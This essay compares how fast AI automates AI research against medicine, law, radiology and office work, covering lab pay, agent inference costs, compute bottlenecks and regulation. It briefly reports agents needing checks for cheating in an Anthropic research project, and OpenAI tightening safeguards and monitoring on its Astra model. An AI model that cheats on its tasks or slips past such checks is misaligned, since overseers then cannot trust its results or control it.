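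So the restriction on Astra changed what OpenAI's researchers worked on much more than how much work they did. It could still have slowed the most advanced work, since experiments on a weaker model are a poor way to learn how the stronger one behaves. But if a safety rule covers only one model, a lab can keep automating its research with the others.

The people in charge also see strong reasons both to go fast and to slow down. Pachocki, who leads research at a company with a deadline for automating it, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn points out that Pachocki's position is circular, because his best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to build defences, including against the dangers that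 such models create.

Anthropic's record shows why a lab might not slow down alone. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". In June it argued for a verifiable pause, provided that several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, thought such an agreement unlikely with three of the main labs preparing to go public.

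In the example of the two labs, lab A loses its entire lead if it stops for six months and B doesn't. If both stop, A loses nothing, but it has to be confident that B has really stopped. The prospect of a growing lead therefore makes a lab less willing to pause alone and gives it more to gain from an agreement it can check. Without such an agreement, safety commitments will probably cause short interruptions like OpenAI's in July, and are unlikely to change which work AI takes over first.

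### Self-driving cars

Even when companies badly want to automate a job, it may not happen soon. Google began its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. The goal was clear, and the market was enormous. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could use such cars within five years. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in Phoenix. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on a competitor, Cruise, before it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. In 2026 Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all the world's taxis and lorries.

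A 2012 ranking of jobs by how hard companies were trying to automate them would probably have put driving near the top and programming much lower. It would have been a very poor forecast of which jobs would be automated first, so the labs' enthusiasm for automating AI research isn't enough to show that it will happen early.

Driving was slow to automate for reasons that mostly don't apply to a small machine learning experiment. A failed attempt can kill someone, and checking that a car is safe takes a very long time. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers. Each new city also has different roads, weather and rules.

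Partial automation is also worth much more to an AI lab than to a taxi company. A taxi that drives itself for 99% of its miles saves nothing on wages if a person has to sit in it for the other 1%, although carmakers could sell driver assistance to private owners. An agent that does half of a researcher's tasks frees up a large part of the researcher's day, even if it can't do the other half. Labs therefore benefit at each stage of progress, which makes it easier for them to keep investing.

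Zuckerberg's explanation of why coding agents came first also puts less weight on what labs want. He pointed to the digital format of the work, its quick feedback, and programmers' willingness to work at getting an agent to run properly. Meta would prefer to lead in personal agents for billions of people, but by July 2026 it hadn't yet released the one it was promising. Effort seems to bring results quickly where the work already suits AI methods, and much more slowly elsewhere.

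Some of a lab's work does resemble driving, such as decisions about the final training run, where a mistake is very expensive. The lab has to keep paying somebody to oversee these decisions until it trusts the agent with nearly all of them. Agents could therefore take over most of the engineering within a few years but take far longer to take over the rest, just as driverless taxis arrived long after the first impressive test drives. OpenAI has allowed 18 months to get from an automated intern to an automated researcher. That is realistic only if the automated researcher can still leave the most expensive decisions to people, or if judgement about them proves much easier to train than it has so far.

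## Researchers' pay and the price of running AI agents

Frontier labs spend roughly $1 million to $3 million a year on an average employee, while running an AI agent costs tens of dollars an hour. Labs therefore have a strong reason to use agents for any research work that agents can do. But agents keep getting cheaper, so employers will soon have the same reason to automate jobs that pay much less. The best-paid researchers may also do the work that is hardest to hand over.

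### What frontier labs pay

The best public evidence on pay comes from company accounts. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid an average of £2.3 million per employee in 2025 (about $3.1 million at the October 2026 exchange rate), according to LADbible's *OpenAI London employees get an average of £2.3m per person each year* (2026). The average was £1.1 million the year before, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's report. In 2025 the subsidiary's 110 employees received £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares, or an average of about £790,000 in cash and £1.5 million in shares each.

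AI researchers are paid the most, and the London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff. Researchers there therefore probably earn more than £2.3 million on average. A typical researcher may earn less, because a few very large packages can raise the average a lot.

Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost of Anthropic's staff at more than $100,000 per person per month, or $1.2 million a year. This figure also covers all employees, not only researchers. Assuming 250 eight-hour working days a year, it comes to $600 an hour, and the London average is about $1,500 an hour.

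The most famous offers were far larger. In July 2025 Meta was reportedly offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, reports that Altman confirmed Meta was making offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anybody had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. In November 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis claimed on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in shares over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) attributes the offer to Anthropic, but the claim is unconfirmed. Even if such offers are real, they are a poor guide to what labs would save by automating ordinary research.

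### What an hour of an agent costs

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Tunguz, an investor, counts every day of the year and gets $2.5 million for the 90th percentile.

The median researcher's agents therefore cost about an eighth as much as an average Anthropic employee, and the heavy user's agents cost almost one and a half times as much as that employee. Few researchers used agents on this scale at the start of the year. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's agents cost about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. He guesses that the steep rise after June began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

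OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It values the inference at the API prices that outside customers pay, which are higher than the company's own cost of running the chips. But when chips are scarce, a lab that uses them for its own agents gives up sales to customers, and the API price is a fair measure of the revenue it loses.

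OpenAI doesn't give an hourly cost, but its figures imply that an hour of agent running time cost at least $38 at API prices. If the bottom half of its researchers used nothing, the next 40% used $600 a day each and the top 10% used $7,000 a day each, the average would be $940 a day, and the true average must be higher. Agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday, and $940 divided by 24.8 is about $38.

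In Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision, the agents used about $18,000 of computing over 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. At Anthropic's average staff cost of $600 an hour, the two human researchers' week of work (about 112 hours) would have cost about $67,000, so the agents cost about a quarter as much. That is a smaller saving than the tenfold one an interviewee suggested to Field and colleagues. The comparison also leaves out the time people spent preparing the problem and looking for cheating.

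An agent may also spend an hour of running time waiting for a test to finish or trying the same bad fix repeatedly. Even so, an agent-hour that costs $38 pays for itself if it saves a $600-an-hour researcher just under four minutes, whereas it would have to save a $25-an-hour worker about an hour and a half.

### A researcher, a lawyer and a customer-service worker

AI is cheaper when (c + k)/p + f < w, so high pay (w) is only one part of the cost condition. The table applies the condition to an hour's worth of work in three jobs. The researcher's $600 is Anthropic's average staff cost, and the other numbers are invented. In every job, the agent succeeds at half of its attempts (p = 0.5). The last three columns show AI's cost per finished hour of work at three prices for running one attempt (c), each a ninth of the one before.

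| Job | Person (w) | Check (k) | Adoption (f) | AI at c = $90 | AI at c = $10 | AI at c = $1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | $600 | $20 | $5 | $225 | $65 | $47 |
| Customer-service worker | $25 | $1 | $1 | $183 | $23 | $5 |
| Lawyer | $150 | $50 | $40 | $320 | $160 | $142 |

When an attempt costs $90, AI saves money only on research. At $10 it also costs less than the customer-service worker, and at $1.11 it costs slightly less than the lawyer. AI becomes cheaper than the lawyer last, even though the lawyer earns six times as much as the customer-service worker, because another lawyer has to read the agent's draft and the firm has to deal with confidentiality and liability, and cheaper inference doesn't reduce those costs.

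How long research stays ahead in this example depends on how fast c falls. AI becomes worthwhile for research once an attempt costs less than $277.50, for customer service below $11, and for law below $5. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At the slowest rate, customer service would follow research after about a year and a half, and at the fastest, after less than six months. High pay therefore makes research worth automating first while agents are expensive, but a 24-to-1 gap in pay gives it a fairly short lead.

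The lead could also disappear, because the three jobs may need different models. If a research task needs a model that costs $300 per attempt while a customer's question needs one that costs $5, customer service would be automated first. A fall in the price of a given ability also doesn't necessarily reduce a lab's bill. The median OpenAI researcher's bill rose about twelvefold between April and late August.

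Researchers' pay matters most while agents are in short supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. They equate a researcher's daily work with half a million tokens, based on how much models wrote in METR's research engineering tests. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if expert-level agents cost no more to run than today's models.

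This estimate is probably too high. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, half a million tokens would cost $12.50, while eight hours of agent time at OpenAI cost at least $300. Dividing the estimate by 24 to account for this still leaves over 800,000 full-time agents, while frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Most of those chips serve customers now, but if capacity is anywhere near that large, the shortage that favours automating well-paid jobs may not last long.

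### Two uses for the same chip

Labs also need chips for experiments. Chips that run agents can do some of a researcher's work, but chips that run experiments can make the researcher more valuable, because somebody has to design the experiments and interpret the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the use of chips to run agents, and warns that experiment compute could strongly complement research labour and so limit progress.

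Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, labs use 2% more computing per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The usual formula is

research effort = (γK^a + (1 − γ)L^a)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1)/σ

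K is experiment compute, L is labour from people or agents, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Suppose γ is one half and agents multiply a lab's research labour while its experiment compute stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
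| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each lab's computing per employee with its wages relative to the price of computing. As the price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, labs increased computing per employee more than proportionally. The resulting estimate was σ = 2.58, which made labour and computing look like good substitutes.

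Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of computing with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of the largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

The estimates conflict because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the largest model uses 100 times as much of it, an experiment near that size costs ten times as much. Throughout the period, labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Companies spend a larger share on an input that is getting cheaper when they can substitute it for labour, so the falling price of computing suggests that labs could do this. But the price of large experiments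 rose faster than wages, and companies spend a larger share on an input like that when they can't manage without it.

There is some evidence for each version. If the amount of computing were all that mattered, the size of the largest models shouldn't affect the first estimate, but including it changed the result completely. But the second estimate depends on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption made the number of large experiments a lab could run constant, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

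The first estimate isn't solid either. Calculating the price of computing differently lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just within the range that indicates complements. The whole analysis uses 27 observations from a period when people did nearly all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of that paper's authors add in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for a bottleneck from experiments, or any other input they considered, is not overwhelming.

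Even if σ were zero, a lab could replace its researchers with agents, do the same research, and save the salaries. But the research wouldn't go any faster, and speed is a large part of why labs want to automate research before other work.

### Computing against payroll

The importance of salaries depends on their share of a lab's research budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, with the last sum spread over several years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, in which 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. The two estimates are consistent if much of the "training" money went to runs that never became products.

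If OpenAI's R&D compute cost $4 billion (the $3 billion plus the $1 billion), $3.6 billion of that went to experiments. That would pay for 3,000 people at Anthropic's average cost per person in 2026. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so experiments and salaries may have cost similar amounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

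Spending shares like these also indicate how much labour contributes to research. If a lab divides its budget well, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research grows when the lab adds 1% more of that input. If labour's share is a third and stays constant, doubling labour would increase research by 26%, and doubling research on the same chips would take eight times the labour. Greenblatt's formula gives labour more weight, so doubling research would take only 3.5 times the labour.

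Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on running agents for research. A first indication comes from OpenAI, where agent use averages at least $940 per researcher a day at API prices, or $235,000 a year. That is about a fifth of what Anthropic spends on an average employee. If these figures are typical, agents are already a substantial part of the research budget, though still a smaller part than salaries or experiments.

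Salaries may be shrinking as a share of labs' spending as computing grows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. That would cover about 670,000 employees for a year at the company's current average cost per employee, although much of the computing will serve customers. If computing budgets keep growing faster than payrolls, labs will have less reason to automate research to save on wages, and more reason to want agents that run fewer wasteful experiments.

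### Expensive people who may be hard to replace

High pay may also be a sign that a job is difficult to automate. Somebody who earns $10 million a year costs $5,000 an hour, and may earn it mostly by choosing a few good experiments and stopping a few bad ones. Suppose this person spends 90% of their time on coding and monitoring. A lab would gain a lot by giving that work to an agent, but it would still need the person for the other 10%. High pay is therefore a strong reason to automate researchers' routine tasks early, but a weaker reason to expect that AI will soon do their whole job.

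Some of the pay may be for keeping researchers away from competitors rather than for their research. According to 宁, employers set the largest offers by what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. An agent that did the same work wouldn't prevent that loss, so the lab might keep paying the person to stay. Also, most of the London staff's pay is in shares, while a lab has to buy or rent its chips with cash. For a lab short of cash, a researcher may therefore be cheaper relative to an agent than total pay suggests.

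High pay is a stronger reason to expect early automation in research engineering than in surgery or senior management, because research engineers' work can be checked quickly and failed attempts are harmless. Surgeons and senior executives are also expensive, but few people expect AI to replace them first. A surgeon's failed attempt can harm a patient, and an executive's decisions may take years to prove right or wrong. The people who choose a lab's research programme are more like executives, since they may also wait years to learn whether they chose well.

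### Labs are still hiring

Labs are hiring quickly. They would have little reason to hire more researchers at $600 an hour if agents could do the whole job for $38. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. According to 宁, Anthropic's research staff has since grown by about 150% in a year. During roughly the same period, Claude took over most of the company's coding.

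Meta lost 785 research scientists in a year and hired 778, so its total barely changed. The company evidently still needs them, since it replaced nearly all of those who left.

Labs' continued hiring of researchers is strong evidence that agents can't yet do the whole job, but weaker evidence about how much of it they do. When agents make each researcher more productive, a growing lab may want more researchers, because each one can direct more work. Spending on agents is also rising much faster than the number of staff, so agents account for a growing share of the research labour that labs pay for.

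AI agents would probably replace junior research engineers first, because their work is the easiest to specify and check. If a lab kept adding chips and agents but stopped hiring those engineers, that would be much stronger evidence of replacement than a large inference bill. The published figures don't separate engineers from scientists or junior staff from senior, so replacement could begin some time before outsiders noticed.

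## Adoption inside AI companies and in regulated professions

An AI lab can let its researchers use a new model months before the public gets it. Hospitals can take years to let software read medical scans without a doctor, even if it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. Adoption friction is everything other than ability that causes such delays, including licences, liability, privacy rules, procurement and resistance from staff. In the cost condition, f is the price of this friction, but the delay often matters more than the money.

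### From finished training to daily use

Researchers at frontier labs often start using new models before their public release, according to Toner and colleagues. OpenAI's staff were running experiments on Astra-class models in July 2026, and the company published the model's system card in September. A researcher needs no licence to try a new model, most of the code and data belong to the lab, and the person who decides to use the model is often the one who will work with it. If the new model is worse, she can switch back to the old one the same day.

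An American hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to deal with many more people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes two routes to approval. If a licensed doctor will still read every scan and sign the report, the maker only has to show that its software matches products already on the market. If no doctor will read the scan, the maker also has to show that the software rejects scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones.

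The FDA's review is fairly quick. It aims to decide within 90 days on most devices that resemble existing ones, and within 150 days on most new kinds of device, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. Payment takes longer. The FDA approved software for reading mammograms in 1998, but Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, didn't pay for its use until 2001. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without needing a doctor to interpret them. Doctors got a billing code for this kind of test in 2021, and Medicare set a national price in 2022.

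The hospital also needs a contract that protects patients' data, and insurance against lawsuits. Mousa reports that malpractice policies now often exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR deals with this by covering the damages itself if the clinic follows the instructions exactly.

A retrained model in a medical device may need new approval. Since 2024, FDA guidance has let makers get some planned changes approved in advance, but this helps little if a maker wants to switch to a completely different model. OpenAI now releases a major model every few months, so even a fast approval could leave a hospital one model generation behind.

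Law firms don't need approval for the tool, but under a 2024 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association, lawyers have to understand the AI tools they use, check the output, and in some cases get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information. Lawyers who bill by the hour also can't charge for the hours AI saves them, so a firm that works faster may earn less unless it changes its prices.

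| Obstacle | Frontier lab | Hospital using AI to read scans | Law firm using AI to draft documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the tool | The lab's own safety checks | FDA clearance | None |
| Licensed person | None | A doctor signs the report, with rare exceptions | A lawyer answers for the work |
| Confidential data | Mostly the lab's own | Patients' records | Clients' documents |
| Typical cost of a mistake | Lost time and computing | Harm to a patient and a lawsuit | A lost case, a fine or a lawsuit |
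| Who pays | The lab | Medicare and other insurers | Clients, often by the hour |
| New version | Staff can switch at once | May need new clearance | The firm tests it again |

### What an 83% score leaves open

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as the results come in. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) describes it as a panel of AI doctors that propose diagnoses and then debate and check them.

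Microsoft tested its AI diagnostic system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of them, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

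The physicians were generalists working alone. In a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle the hardest cases, so the 36% understates what a hospital can do, though the study doesn't show by how much.

The cases were also simulated. A real patient may forget to mention a drug or describe the pain badly, and somebody has to notice if their skin looks yellow. Each of the 304 hard cases had a confirmed diagnosis, usually an uncommon one, while most people who see a doctor have something ordinary. Performance on these cases is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms a system would raise in an ordinary clinic. Suppose 1 in 1,000 tired patients has a certain rare disease, and a system recognises 83% of those who have it but also suspects it in 2% of those who don't. Among 10,000 tired patients, it would find about 8 of the 10 real cases and raise about 200 false alarms.

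Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' own. This test on real patients comes well over a year after Microsoft announced results from simulated cases in June 2025. Correct diagnoses in the study would not show that patients end up healthier.

Hospitals have good reason to wait for such evidence. In controlled experiments in the 1990s, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms seemed to help doctors find more cancers. Researchers later examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. By 2010, clinicians were still using such software on about 74% of American mammograms, and Medicare was paying them $7 extra each time. Medicare ended the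 extra payment in 2018. Besides delaying the adoption of good tools, payment rules can therefore encourage clinicians to adopt poor ones.

### Radiologists, ten years after Hinton's forecast

Radiology looks like an easy profession to automate. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* points out that nearly every American X-ray, CT and MRI scan is available digitally. Hospitals also have scans that doctors have already interpreted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices.

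But the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. By Mousa's figures, that is over 60% more than in 2015, while consumer prices rose by a little over a third. In May 2026, 7,469 positions were open, about a fifth of them for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said he meant only the analysis of images, not the whole job.

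One explanation is that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" there. AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI isn't ready.

Radiologists make little use of the assistive products that the FDA has already cleared, and the rules don't explain why. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, just 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using it reported a high degree of success. Most of these products detect a single problem in a single type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist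 told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Radiologists also do much more than read scans. In a 2012 study at three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the reading and the other work per scan stayed the same, the same staff could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many scans, so a hospital would need fewer radiologists unless its scans increased by at least 56%. The study may be a poor guide to the profession today. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans.

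Demand has grown quickly too. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The population is ageing, and Issue Number One (2026) reports that doctors also order more scans because they fear lawsuits. Faster reading can itself increase demand. After a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, its radiologists completed 98% more CT work within a year. American hospitals made similar changes, but scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

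Growing demand explains why there are more radiologists, but not why they still read almost every scan. Up to 2025, they probably did so mainly because AI products were too narrow and unreliable. General models could soon remove that obstacle. The payment rule would then matter much more, because a better model doesn't change who has to do the final read.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

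Governments can also loosen such rules. State and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements to allow a trial and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has assessed requests to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or prescribe controlled substances.

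Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes three phases, in which doctors review every case, then 10% of cases, then a random sample. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. When the AI refused a renewal, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

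At these rates, the AI would approve 720 of every 1,000 requests, and both doctors would object to about 22 of the approvals. If doctors checked only 10% of cases, as they will in the second phase, they would see about two of those 22. The objections may be minor, since the doctors often just wanted more information. But small trials can't rule out rare harm. If none of the 250 patients planned for the first phase came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence).

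The state had removed the legal barrier to renewals without a doctor, but seven months after the launch nobody was yet willing to stop having doctors review every one. The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the trial only after it had started, called for its suspension in April. Officials kept it going and set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah had approved pilots by three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on. Utah's waivers are open to companies in any sector and last one to three years, so other professions could lose some of their protection in the same way.

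### Which industries use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The table combines figures from the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) with later health care figures from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Sector | Businesses using AI | All businesses at the time | Survey period ending |
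|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 19.8% | 3 May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 19.8% | 3 May 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | 24.6% | 4 October 2026 |
| Retail | about 14% | 19.8% | 3 May 2026 |

The share of work done at a computer seems to predict this order better than regulation does. Finance is heavily regulated, yet its businesses are more than twice as likely as shops to use AI, and health care is above the national average. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* notes that professional services and education are also among the leaders nationally, while agriculture, transport and construction lag.

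However, a clinic counts as a user even if only its receptionist has asked a chatbot to write a letter. In a separate Census Bureau survey of individuals in March 2026, health care workers reported using AI less at work than people in other occupations did, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). Regulation probably affects what people let AI do more than whether they use it.

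The figures also depend heavily on who is surveyed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 69% of firms used AI. But nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. None of these surveys separates AI labs from other businesses. The information sector, for example, also includes film companies and newspapers.

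### People who accept automation and people who fight it

AI research might be automated early partly because AI researchers seem to accept the risk of automating themselves. OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents faster than its other teams, which is some evidence of this. But people may welcome a tool that speeds up their work without wanting to be replaced, and Meta's employees protested when they thought the company was recording them to train AI to replace them.

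Lab staff who are paid partly in shares also have an unusual financial reason to help automate their own work. If automating research makes the company more valuable, they could gain even if they lose their jobs. A radiologist who helps train an AI system usually owns no part of the company that sells it.

Organised workers can slow automation even in office jobs that need no licence. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under their contract, studios now can't require a writer to use AI, and text from an AI model doesn't count as a writer's work when the studios decide credits and pay.

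Not all doctors oppose AI, despite the reaction of Utah's licensing board. In a physician survey cited by RT Medical, 66% said they used AI daily or weekly, and 67% expected doctors who kept up with it to earn more than those who didn't. Doctors may mainly resist AI that makes decisions without them.

### Friction inside the labs

Labs have their own rules, which have become stricter. When OpenAI restored its training environments after the July 2026 shutdown, it added significant restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit them. Some training resumed under stronger controls, while other training stayed paused. Until the security limits on Astra took effect in August, most chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models were used to test the new safeguards.

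OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves well throughout training, and these checks may delay models long after the pause in reinforcement learning. Even so, the pause lasted only two weeks, while Medicare took three years to start paying for mammogram software. OpenAI could also decide for itself when to resume.

Human review of code shows the same difference between AI companies and regulated professions. If an engineer spends one hour a day reading colleagues' changes and everyone starts writing eight times as much code, that reading would take eight hours. Anthropic could drop human review as soon as it trusted Claude's reviews enough, but a hospital that dropped its radiologists' final read would lose its Medicare payments, however good its AI was.

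Governments are starting to pay attention to how labs work. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most measures against the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some of them law. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Toner and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the first such laws didn't focus on how far labs had automated their research. OpenAI has since called for a legal duty to track this publicly.

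Having to report a risk is a much smaller obstacle than having to get permission, as makers of medical devices do. If lawmakers required labs to get approval before handing more of their research to agents, AI R&D would lose much of its advantage over medicine. Like the labs' own safety commitments, such a rule would slow AI research without slowing other office work.

### Office work with few rules

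For now, AI is much easier to adopt in AI research than in medicine or law, but the same is true of a great deal of other work. Only about a fifth of American workers hold a government licence for their job. A company needs no approval to use AI for advertising copy, market research, routine translation or most customer service, and some of this work already shows signs of job losses. At Facebook and Instagram, machines make 94% and 98% of decisions about harmful or forbidden posts, respectively, according to Mousa. That work has fast feedback and enormous volume, and no licensed professional has to sign off on it.

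The date a job is automated is roughly the date AI becomes able to do it plus the delay before people let it, so the order depends on ability as well as friction. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI could replace radiologists and advertising copywriters in 2027 and AI researchers in 2029. If the delay is eight years for radiologists, one year for copywriters and almost nothing for researchers, AI replaces copywriters in 2028, researchers in 2029 and radiologists in 2035. Low friction moves research ahead of radiology but not ahead of copywriting, because AI replaces copywriters before it is able to do research.

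AI labs need less training and persuasion to adopt AI than most lightly regulated offices do, because many of the users helped to build the system. An advertising agency has to choose a product, connect it to its files, train its staff and persuade sceptical managers, all of which take time even without a regulator. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Software companies share much of the labs' advantage, because their programmers already understand the tools and an agent can do their work without anyone's permission. Easier adoption therefore gives AI research hardly any lead over ordinary programming.

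## Which kinds of work AI has taken over first

By late 2026, AI had changed enough kinds of work that the six reasons could be compared with what had happened. AI had gone furthest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work. But years earlier it had begun to take work from translators, customer-service staff and freelance writers, who earn much less and whose work no program can grade reliably.

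### Mathematics

A proof checker such as Lean can score mathematical proofs automatically and almost perfectly. Somebody writes the theorem and a step-by-step proof in Lean's formal language. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. A proof with a single gap fails, however convincing it looks.

This strictness matters most when good attempts are rare. Suppose one attempted proof in 100,000 is correct. A referee who wrongly accepts 0.1% of the bad ones would pass about 100 false proofs for every correct one, while Lean would pass only the correct one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean also accepts a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

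In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture only the year before. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

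OpenAI had already released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, also with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm can do it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and Lean verified it too.

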